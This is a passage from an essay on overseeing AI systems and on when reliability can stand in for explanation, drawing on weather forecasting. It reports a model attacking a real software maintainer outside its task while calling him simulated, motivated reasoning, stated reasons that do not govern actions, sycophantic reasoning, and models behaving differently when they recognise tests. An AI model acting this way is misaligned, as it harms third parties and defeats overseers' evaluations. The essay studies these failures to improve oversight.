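The descriptions contain many confabulations. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 wrote that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that it didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer during training. According to the 2026 forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of the verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people or things and 24 percent about other details.

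Anthropic's team therefore reads descriptions for their themes and gives more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true. This is sensible for finding leads, but many of the questions overseers ask are about details. They may need to know whether the model ignored a patient's allergy, not just that the text is about medicine.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem can get worse with training. The researchers retrained the tool on three open models, and as the reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. In the four versions that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. For example, one text gave a singer's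 real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Yet the same descriptions were informative. Given only a description, another model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. The singer example suggests how a description can be both wrong and informative. "Scott Gellell" is the wrong name, but it still conveys to the reconstructor that the text is giving somebody's real name, and even something about the spelling. Training can therefore reward a false claim that improves the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims that a reconstruction depends on from claims that are true.

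Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims against the text that came before the activation, so their figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. That text wouldn't support a claim that the model will end the next line with "rabbit", but the claim could still be accurate.

The forum post reports a more troubling experiment, in which two verbalisers were trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one normally and the other with a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The normal version explained 0.70 of the variance and the other 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the second version's claims were implausible. Even the normal version's share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. The model was small and the training data limited, and Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 did much better,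 but with a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. A high reconstruction score is therefore very little evidence of accuracy.

Training removed one kind of falsehood. When the warm-start summaries all ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A bias that varied with the text might be much harder to remove.

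Denamganaï tested whether a reader, itself a language model, could rank a true description of a conversation above several false ones with a detail or two changed. The reader saw either the full transcript or the verbaliser's text. On a scale where 0 is its score with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100 is perfect, it scored 92 to 100 with the transcript. With the verbaliser's text, it scored 12 for one model and about 25 for another. Readers were much better at working out which conversation a description came from, so the text identified the subject but lost most of the details that distinguished a true description from a false one.

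The transcript leaves some questions open, including whether a hint caused the model's answer. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also tried to detect a hint's influence, but their scores stopped improving early in training. A sentence describing the content of a model's internal state may be least helpful when an overseer wants to know what caused the model's answer.

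Some of these faults are fixable. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones during a short final stage of training, which made its descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. Lek and colleagues trained the reconstructor to learn the full range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of false claims while keeping most of the improvement in usefulness.

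Bazzani and Mossing also show that the descriptions can contain information that a model doesn't give when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, from descriptions of its own activations while reading the text than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may shrink as models get better at reporting what they know.

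### Is a fluent sentence evidence of a belief?

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies a state and a part that describes what the state does. In their example, the first part lists words the state is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the list of words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But those were claims about the text, so the result doesn't show that claims about the model's thinking are true.

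The verbaliser's language of thoughts and intentions also has an obvious source other than the activation. For the warm start, Claude was prompted to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'", and the verbaliser learned to write from Claude's answers. The verbaliser was also a copy of a model trained on human writing, so it would probably write this way whether or not the model under study had any beliefs.

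Researchers could measure how much the wording matters by training two verbalisers on the same activations. One would be warm-started with phrases such as "suspects a test", and the other with phrases such as "this pattern is common in text that resembles exam questions". If both reconstructed the activations equally well, the talk of suspicion would be a matter of style. The experiment with false summaries gives some reason to expect that result.

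Some of these sentences may still reflect states that deserve to be called beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for belief, and the reward experiment offers some evidence for only one of them, use. Reading more descriptions can't establish the other three, because the same translator produces every description.

Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it, and mark the first kind as hypotheses until someone has changed the state and checked the model's behaviour. They also propose that developers publish how often the tool's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of how much readers should doubt the rest. The "penalty" edit shows that changing a state and checking the behaviour can take fairly little effort, at least for ordinary behaviour.

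How much checking a sentence needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. An engineer loses little by following up a doubtful lead, as Anthropic's engineers did with the Russian replies. But a regulator who wanted to penalise a company because its model "intended to mislead the grader" would need evidence that didn't come from the translator.

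## Counterfactual tests and prediction of behaviour

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on a translator or the model's own account can change something and watch what the model does. Some researchers think an overseer understands a system to the extent that she can predict what it would do if things were different. They judge an explanation by whether it improves her predictions.

A counterfactual test is demanding if the changes it uses are varied enough. A commuter may know that her bus runs late on Mondays, but only someone who understands what causes the delays could predict what would happen if the company changed the route.

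### Measuring what an explanation adds

*Simulatability* is the improvement in someone's predictions that an explanation brings about. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then tries again with the model's explanation of its first answer. The score is:

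simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In an invented example, a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the small deposit as the reason. The bank makes 100 altered copies of the application and asks staff to predict the model's decision on each. Without the explanation, they get 70 right, mostly by assuming that larger deposits help. With it, they get the same 70 right, because it adds nothing to what they had already assumed. Simulatability, the gain in accuracy from the explanation, is therefore 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, even though the staff find the explanation convincing.

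Now suppose the model really gives most weight to how long applicants have lived at their address. An explanation that mentioned this would sound petty, but it might raise the staff's score to 90, giving it a simulatability of 0.20.

### Do models' own explanations help?

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, first applied this kind of test to explanations that models write freely. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

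On yes-or-no questions, people who read the models' explanations predicted their answers correctly about 80 percent of the time. How plausible people found an explanation barely correlated with how well it helped people predict the answers (0.01 to 0.02). The raters agreed with one another much more, at about 0.38, so careless rating can't account for the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make them informative.

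The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because nobody made the same predictions without the explanations. People could also skip a question if the explanation didn't settle it, and they skipped about four in ten.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included the missing comparison. Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15, and they also helped people. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted well. Explanations written after the answer helped at least as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. This is easier to explain if explanations help mostly by revealing what the model treats as true than if they help by recording how it reached its answer.

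*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, so their explanations can reveal things an outside observer couldn't work out. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that, for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, explanations from two Qwen models gave predictors no advantage over the transcript alone. This held for all five predictors, from a small Google model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but harmed the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

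The results probably differ because each study had people or models predict different things. When a model gives an ordinary answer, readers can learn from its explanation which facts and rules it is applying. When a model does something strange, which is when overseers most need help, its explanation may be a plausible story that a strong predictor would do better to ignore.

### Training a model to explain itself better

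A developer who can score explanations by prediction can also train on the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with planted cues like those in the hint experiment:

1. They gave a model the same question with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion.
2. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicted the answer without it.
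3. When the simulator was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts until the simulator got it right.
4. Training then made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely, and reasoning that misled the simulator less likely.

This procedure does not discourage the model from following the cue. In one example, a woman has eaten a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was acceptable. The model's answer matched the user's view both before and after training, but after training its reasoning contained arguments that she was in the wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A reader can tell from this that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

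On one set of logic questions, the simulator caught 12 percent of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it caught 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Hase and Potts's reward, unlike Google's accidental penalty, depends on whether the reasoning predicts what the model does, so a model can't earn it just by writing reasoning that looks harmless.

The improvement was narrow. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Before training, seeing the reasoning as well as the answer improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on two of four datasets. Training raised this gain to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two datasets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers became more predictable. Training hardly helped with cues that argued against an answer, and Hase and Potts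 saw no transfer between planted cues and general changes. The models seem to have learned to disclose the kinds of influence that researchers planted, which is useful but falls short of learning to explain themselves.

### A predictor that gives no reasons

An overseer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour may not need an explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a "behaviour forecaster", which reads one run of a reasoning model and outputs only numbers. To get training data, they ran the model ten times on each question, then ten times on each version of the question with one part removed. From these runs they calculated how often the model repeats an answer and how much each part of the question affects its answer. The forecaster started as a copy of the model and learned to predict these figures from a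 single run.

Levy and his co-authors compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same run and were asked to predict the same outcomes. The scores below are rank correlations, which are 1 when a predictor puts all the cases in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the right one.

| What is predicted | Model studied | Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
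| How much each part of the question matters | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| How often the model repeats its answer | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Whether a hint changed the answer | OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.800 | 0.768 | 0.668 |

The forecaster beat the better of the two readers by 0.13, 0.47 and 0.03, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The 0.03 lead could be due to chance, since the 610 test runs came from only 122 original examples. This forecaster had first learned how much each part of a question matters. A version trained directly on hints scored 0.732, below Opus 4.6.

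These results don't quite show that learned prediction beats explanation. The readers compared with the forecaster saw the model's working, but no explanation written to help with these predictions. The forecaster had also trained on many earlier runs of the same model, which the readers had never seen. The comparison would be fairer if the readers could study a few hundred past runs first.

Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading does not reveal. Their results for OLMo support this for one task but not really for the other. Without the reasoning, the forecaster's score for repeated answers fell from 0.568 to 0.316, but its score for which parts of the question matter fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. For the second task, the forecaster had apparently learned what tends to influence this particular model and hardly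 needed the reasoning.

That kind of knowledge transfers poorly to new datasets. A forecaster trained on two datasets and tested on a third without further training had scores between 0.005 and 0.242 for repeated answers. A bank could still use a forecaster on familiar applications to decide which ones a person should review. The bank could even tell a refused applicant which part of her application probably mattered, and check by running the application again without that part. But an engineer who wanted to repair the model would learn little from the forecaster about what to change.

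### Replaying an incident

Counterfactual tests can also show whether a stated reason was the real one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

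The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. This suggests a human-style reason for the attack, namely that the model believed no real person was involved. If so, the model should stop attacking once it has good evidence that the maintainer is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction.

When the text of a long task grows too long, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly implied a simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary, using simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, and separately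 asked it about its situation. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its rate of attack didn't fall. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

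The simple reason therefore doesn't explain the model's behaviour, because the evidence changed its answers but not its actions. The opinion it gave when asked wasn't controlling what it did. This matters for correction as well as blame. An overseer who accepted the stated reason might have tried to fix the fault by telling the model more clearly which people were real, but the replays indicate that this wouldn't have worked.

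The right replacement for that reason is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers keep such files. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably wasn't the cause.

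This is suggestive, but in these replays the convenient conclusion was also the false one. A careless reasoner with no motive might make errors in the same direction if the setting looked artificial enough. Researchers could distinguish motivated reasoning from carelessness by designing a task that is easier to finish if the person is real, then checking whether the bad arguments now favour the conclusion that the person is real.

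Other explanations also fit. In Bratman's terms, the model may have accepted for the purposes of the task that the maintainer was simulated, without believing it. Or its safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, a possibility that Järviniemi's team also raises. A developer would respond differently to each explanation, but can't tell from the replays which one is right without more information about the training.

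The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. An overseer's view of the other three would therefore have depended on which of the two questions they asked.

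### Choosing what to change

The AISI team varied the evidence about the maintainer because the model's own words suggested that this evidence mattered. If the attack had depended mainly on the record of failed attempts in the summary, clarifying the evidence about the maintainer would not have revealed it. People can test only the causes they already suspect, and they tend to suspect causes that would motivate a person. Interventions on internal states have the same weakness, as do tests that follow Friedman and Duede's advice to start from behaviour.

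Removing each part of a question in turn, as Levy's team did, requires less guesswork, but it can't show the effect of something that wasn't in the question.

Some triggers are also too rare to find by ordinary testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found four, none of them the AISI incident. All four came from tests built by one outside partner, in which the model was told it had no internet access but was then connected by a faulty set-up. A tester who used only other environments could have run millions of tests without seeing this behaviour.

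### How much a clean record proves

If a model passes every test, its failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose it fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

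*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in *n* tests, then, an overseer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Järviniemi's team also ran models through each of 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task in 60 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did so in 300 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 1 percent (3/300). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so in 500 runs, which puts its rate below about 0.6 percent.

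Both limits are too optimistic because the runs weren't independent. Opus 5.5 went through each scenario three times. If the three attempts at a scenario always turned out alike, the 300 runs would amount to only 100 tests, and the limit would rise to 3 percent. The right limit is probably between 1 and 3 percent.

Even a 1 percent limit on the failure rate is high for a widely used system, since it allows 10,000 failures in a million tasks. A developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

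More seriously, the calculation covers only cases like the tests. Suppose a share *q* of the cases in real use are of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails in those at some other rate *r*. Its overall failure rate is then

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*

Testing puts an upper bound on *p* but gives no information about *r*. If 5 percent of real cases are of the new kind and the model fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6 percent, even after 300 clean tests. Further tests of the old kind would reduce only the 1 percent.

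GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in 500 test runs, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly cited the attack being harmful or outside the task. If real systems have fewer obstacles than the tests did, GPT-5.5's results may be a poor guide to how it would behave there.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can recognise tests may behave differently in them than in real use. If it recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, it could pass a million tests and still fail often in ordinary use. The same problem can arise with people. Critics of studies on firearms examiners worry that examiners who know they are being tested may work differently.

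In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models' reasoning mentioned one far more often, and those models attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop in attacks.

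Tests could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that its tools' results were fabricated.

Järviniemi's team still advises evaluators to take such failures seriously. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, and OpenAI has found signs in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use that a model thought it was in a simulation.

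More realistic tests should help, and so might tools that detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its activations, if they become reliable enough. An overseer can also check a random sample of the model's actions in real use. The 3/*n* limit then applies to the cases she cares about, as long as the model and its uses stay much the same. But she can find failures only after they happen, and she needs a way to tell whether each sampled action was a failure.

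## How weather services came to rely on opaque forecasting models

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Since 2025, several weather services have used this quick feedback to bring machine-learned models into daily operation, although nobody can explain in any detail how those models arrive at a forecast. An overseer who samples an AI agent's real work often has no such answer to compare it with.

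### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. It solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to get the values a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast.

Physics-based forecasting takes a great deal of calculation. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German weather service's global grid has about 2.95 million columns of boxes. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 levels per column and two-minute steps for ICON, the service's physics-based model. A ten-day forecast therefore updates 354 million boxes 7,200 times, or about 2.5 trillion updates in total.

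In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if beings like that person could never know all of those parts. By this definition, physics-based forecasts were opaque long before machine learning. A meteorologist can read every equation in the ICON weather model and still be unable to trace why it predicted a storm over Hamburg and not Bremen.

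A learned model forecasts with weights trained on decades of past weather instead of solving these equations. The training data is usually a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of the global atmosphere from old observations and a physics-based model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves most European weather services, has a learned model called AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the current state for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single chip.

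Both kinds of model are opaque, but in different ways. ICON is hard to follow because it is so large, though each number in it stands for something, such as the wind in a particular box. Most of the numbers inside AIFS have no such meaning. Rerunning a physics-based forecast also normally gives the same result down to the last digit, a convenience that engineers at the German service were used to. The service gave this up with its learned model, AICON, because guaranteeing it would have taken too much computing time.

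### From experiment to daily use

ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023, made the forecasts public, and declared the model operational 16 months later. The German service ran AICON around the clock for six months before putting it into full use, and AICON's forecasts now contribute to official weather warnings. The American agency NOAA built its model by further training GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on the agency's own data.

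| Service | Learned model | Operational since | Better than its physics-based model at | Worse at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS, single forecast and ensemble | February and July 2025 | Most measures, including cyclone tracks | Cyclone intensity |
| NOAA | AIGFS | December 2025 | Many large-scale features, cyclone tracks | Cyclone intensity |
| German weather service | AICON | March 2026 | Most surface measures in the first few days | Surface pressure after about two days, strong winds |

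(An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly, so that their spread shows how uncertain the outcome is.)

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors in forecasts several days ahead were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Its rainfall forecasts were about 10 percent better, equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of warning. In May 2026, ECMWF released a second version that also forecasts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

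Forecasts are less accurate in some cases than the averages suggest. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours, ECMWF found that both of its ensembles underestimated the peak, and that the learned one, AIFS, seemed to do so by more. This is probably partly because AIFS divides the world into larger boxes.

None of these services has switched off its physics-based model. NOAA (2025) combined 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and the combination consistently beat either set alone. A likely reason is that the two kinds of model make different types of errors, as Wallace Hogsett of the National Hurricane Center explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Neel Nanda hopes that combining behavioural and internal tests of AI systems will bring the same benefit that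 weather services have measured.

The learned models also still depend on physics-based systems. Most of them get their starting conditions from a physics-based system that combines the latest observations, and they learned from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather produced by such systems. A service that abandoned its physics-based model would therefore lose a backup and a source of the starting conditions and training data that learned models use.

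### Can reliability replace explanation?

Alex John London (2019) defends this kind of reliance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it steadies mood. Medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, so London would rather trust careful tests of whether something works for a stated purpose. He thinks it would be a mistake to accept a less accurate system in order to get an explanation.

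Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) generalize the argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's results even if they can't understand how it works. They list four sources of evidence for reliability, all of which weather services use: checks of the program and comparison of its results with the world, tests of whether the results survive small changes, the history of similar methods, and expert judgement.

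Durán and Jongsma limit their conclusion to belief. A doctor who has good reason to believe a prediction must still decide what to do about it, and they think reliability alone can't justify that decision.

Any theory that bases justification on reliability faces the objection that every forecast belongs to many classes, and a model may be reliable in only some of them. Suppose AIFS predicts that a typhoon will stay weak. Its record over all forecasts is excellent, its record on typhoon tracks is very good, and its record on typhoon intensity is worse than the physics-based model's. The forecaster should use the intensity record, but she could keep narrowing the class, to typhoons in April or typhoons that strengthen quickly, until hardly any past cases are left. Services handle this by publishing separate scores for many variables, regions and seasons, which works as long as somebody has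 thought of the right category.

A second objection comes from medicine. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were correct, but these patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it, whereas more testing on the same records would have confirmed it.

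London could fairly reply that nobody had tested the model for that use. A trial in which the model's advice determined the treatment might have exposed the fault, but it could have seriously harmed patients. Reading the rule put no one at risk, so the case shows that an explanation can be a safe substitute for a dangerous test.

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard raise a different objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a slightly less accurate system that people understand could do more good. Researchers can measure whether it does, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that explanations often don't help.

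### What forecasters ask for

Forecasters are a good group to ask because they have spent their whole careers working with models they can't follow. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about new tools for predicting hail or storm type. Before the interview, each forecaster rated 20 kinds of information about a forecasting tool, once for learning to use it and once for using it at work.

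At least half of the respondents rated seven things as essential in both settings. They wanted to compare the tool with observations and to know how well it had performed, how it performed against other tools, and how it fails. They also wanted to know what goes into it, see the inputs behind a given output, and interact with it. Most of these concern the tool's track record or ways to check it.

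However, all 16 thought that knowing why a tool works or fails is essential or useful when learning it. Judging from the interviews, they meant different things by this. One forecaster said that if a model does well, "I don't need to know what was in it". Another wanted to know a model's strengths and limitations but not necessarily how its developers had derived it. A third distrusted black boxes and wouldn't believe a tool without understanding it and seeing it in action, but said that the inner workings matter less once trust is there.

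This seems a sensible way to divide the work, although 16 interviews can't settle it. An explanation helps newcomers guess where a tool will fail, and later they can rely on experience instead.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024) drew on a larger set of interviews, with 29 forecasters, and found them tentatively open to AI. Labelling a product as AI didn't lower their opinion of it, and some became more excited. Several worried that AI would replace them. Both studies took place before any of these services had a learned global model in operation, so forecasters' views may have changed since.

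At the German service, forecasters compared AICON with other models almost every day from September 2025. Göcke and colleagues report the forecasters' impressions without numbers. The forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON for Central Europe and useful in daily work. They also noticed tendencies that a forecaster can act on the next morning: AICON underestimated strong winds, produced smoother maps and sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains on rain.

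Explanations of individual forecasts have been less popular. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, built three kinds for a Korean model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead. One showed how well the model had done in similar weather, another showed how confident it was, and the third was a heat map of the parts of the radar image that had influenced the forecast. Four forecasters tried them. The first two explanations raised their trust somewhat, but the forecasters found the heat map hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use it, partly because they have to decide quickly.

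Four people is a very small sample, and the heat maps did prove useful. By averaging 75 of them, the researchers found that the model mostly uses radar data from within about 150 kilometres. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so forecasts for three or more hours ahead may be guesses. Developers can use this finding to improve the model, but forecasters only need to know that the later forecasts may be unreliable.

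The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that, in a survey of over 6,000 British adults, about 80 percent would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40 percent with AI ones. The Met Office doesn't use purely AI models in its operational forecasts, so the public has no track record to judge them by yet. About a fifth of respondents said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1 percent for physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Very few of them can have understood how a physics-based model works, so their confidence in it more likely comes from decades of comparing forecasts with the weather that followed.

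### How a good score can reward a bad forecast

A model's track record depends on how its forecasts are scored. Many learned models are trained to minimize squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, added up over the map. This has an odd effect on their rain forecasts.

Suppose 10 millimetres of rain fall in cell A and none in the neighbouring cell B. One model forecasts 10 in B and none in A, so it has the right amount in slightly the wrong place. Another forecasts 5 in each. Their squared errors are:

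- rain in the wrong cell: (0 − 10)² + (10 − 0)² = 200
- blurred rain: (5 − 10)² + (5 − 0)² = 50

Forecasters call this the double penalty, because the first model is penalized once for missing the rain in A and again for the false alarm in B. A forecast of no rain at all would have had an error of 100, half that of the model that correctly predicted a downpour but put it in the wrong place.

Blurring is in fact the best policy for a model that can't tell where the rain will fall. If the chance of rain in A is *p*, the expected squared error there from forecasting an amount *x* is

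*p*(10 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²

This is smallest when *x* = 10*p*, the average of the possible outcomes. With even odds, the model should forecast 5 millimetres in each cell, even though that won't happen. A city that issues flood warnings when the forecast reaches 8 millimetres would never issue one.

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that a Chinese learned model had the lowest temperature errors of all the models they compared after the seventh day. Someone choosing a model by those errors alone would have picked it. But they also found that it kept its errors low by suppressing the weather patterns it couldn't predict. Its winds on day ten had too little energy even in patterns thousands of kilometres wide.

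Developers have several ways to reduce blurring. In July 2026 the US service replaced squared error at each grid point with a score that compares patterns of different sizes. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) reports that this and two other changes reduced blurring and improved forecasts of cyclone intensity. The German service trained AICON on single three-hour steps because weather is more predictable over three hours than over several days. As a result, AICON's maps are sharper than those of most comparable models, though still smoother than ICON's.

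Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning backfired in a similar way, but the weather services could see the problem directly because they also had maps of the actual rainfall.

### Tests that go beyond the score

A forecast can be good merely because it started from a good estimate of the current weather, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. The World Meteorological Organization's intercomparison, which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, therefore collects two sets of forecasts. In one, each service starts from its own estimate, and in the other, every service starts from ECMWF's. Each set has 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, starting three days apart so that they are reasonably independent. The organisers chose 2024 because many of the learned models had trained on data up to 2022.

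When the German physics-based model started from ECMWF's estimate of initial conditions, its temperature errors became indistinguishable from those of ECMWF's own model, so most of its disadvantage had come from its starting point. Two learned models from the United States and Canada also improved, but they had been trained on ECMWF data and may have done better only because ECMWF's estimate resembled that data. The organisers plan to check this with a German learned model that was not trained on ECMWF data.

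The project also checks for physically impossible forecasts. An early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convection (the rising air that produces showers) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems by adding a final step to the model that sets negative rainfall to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the rain forecasts more accurate, and nobody had to find out where in the network the negative values came from.

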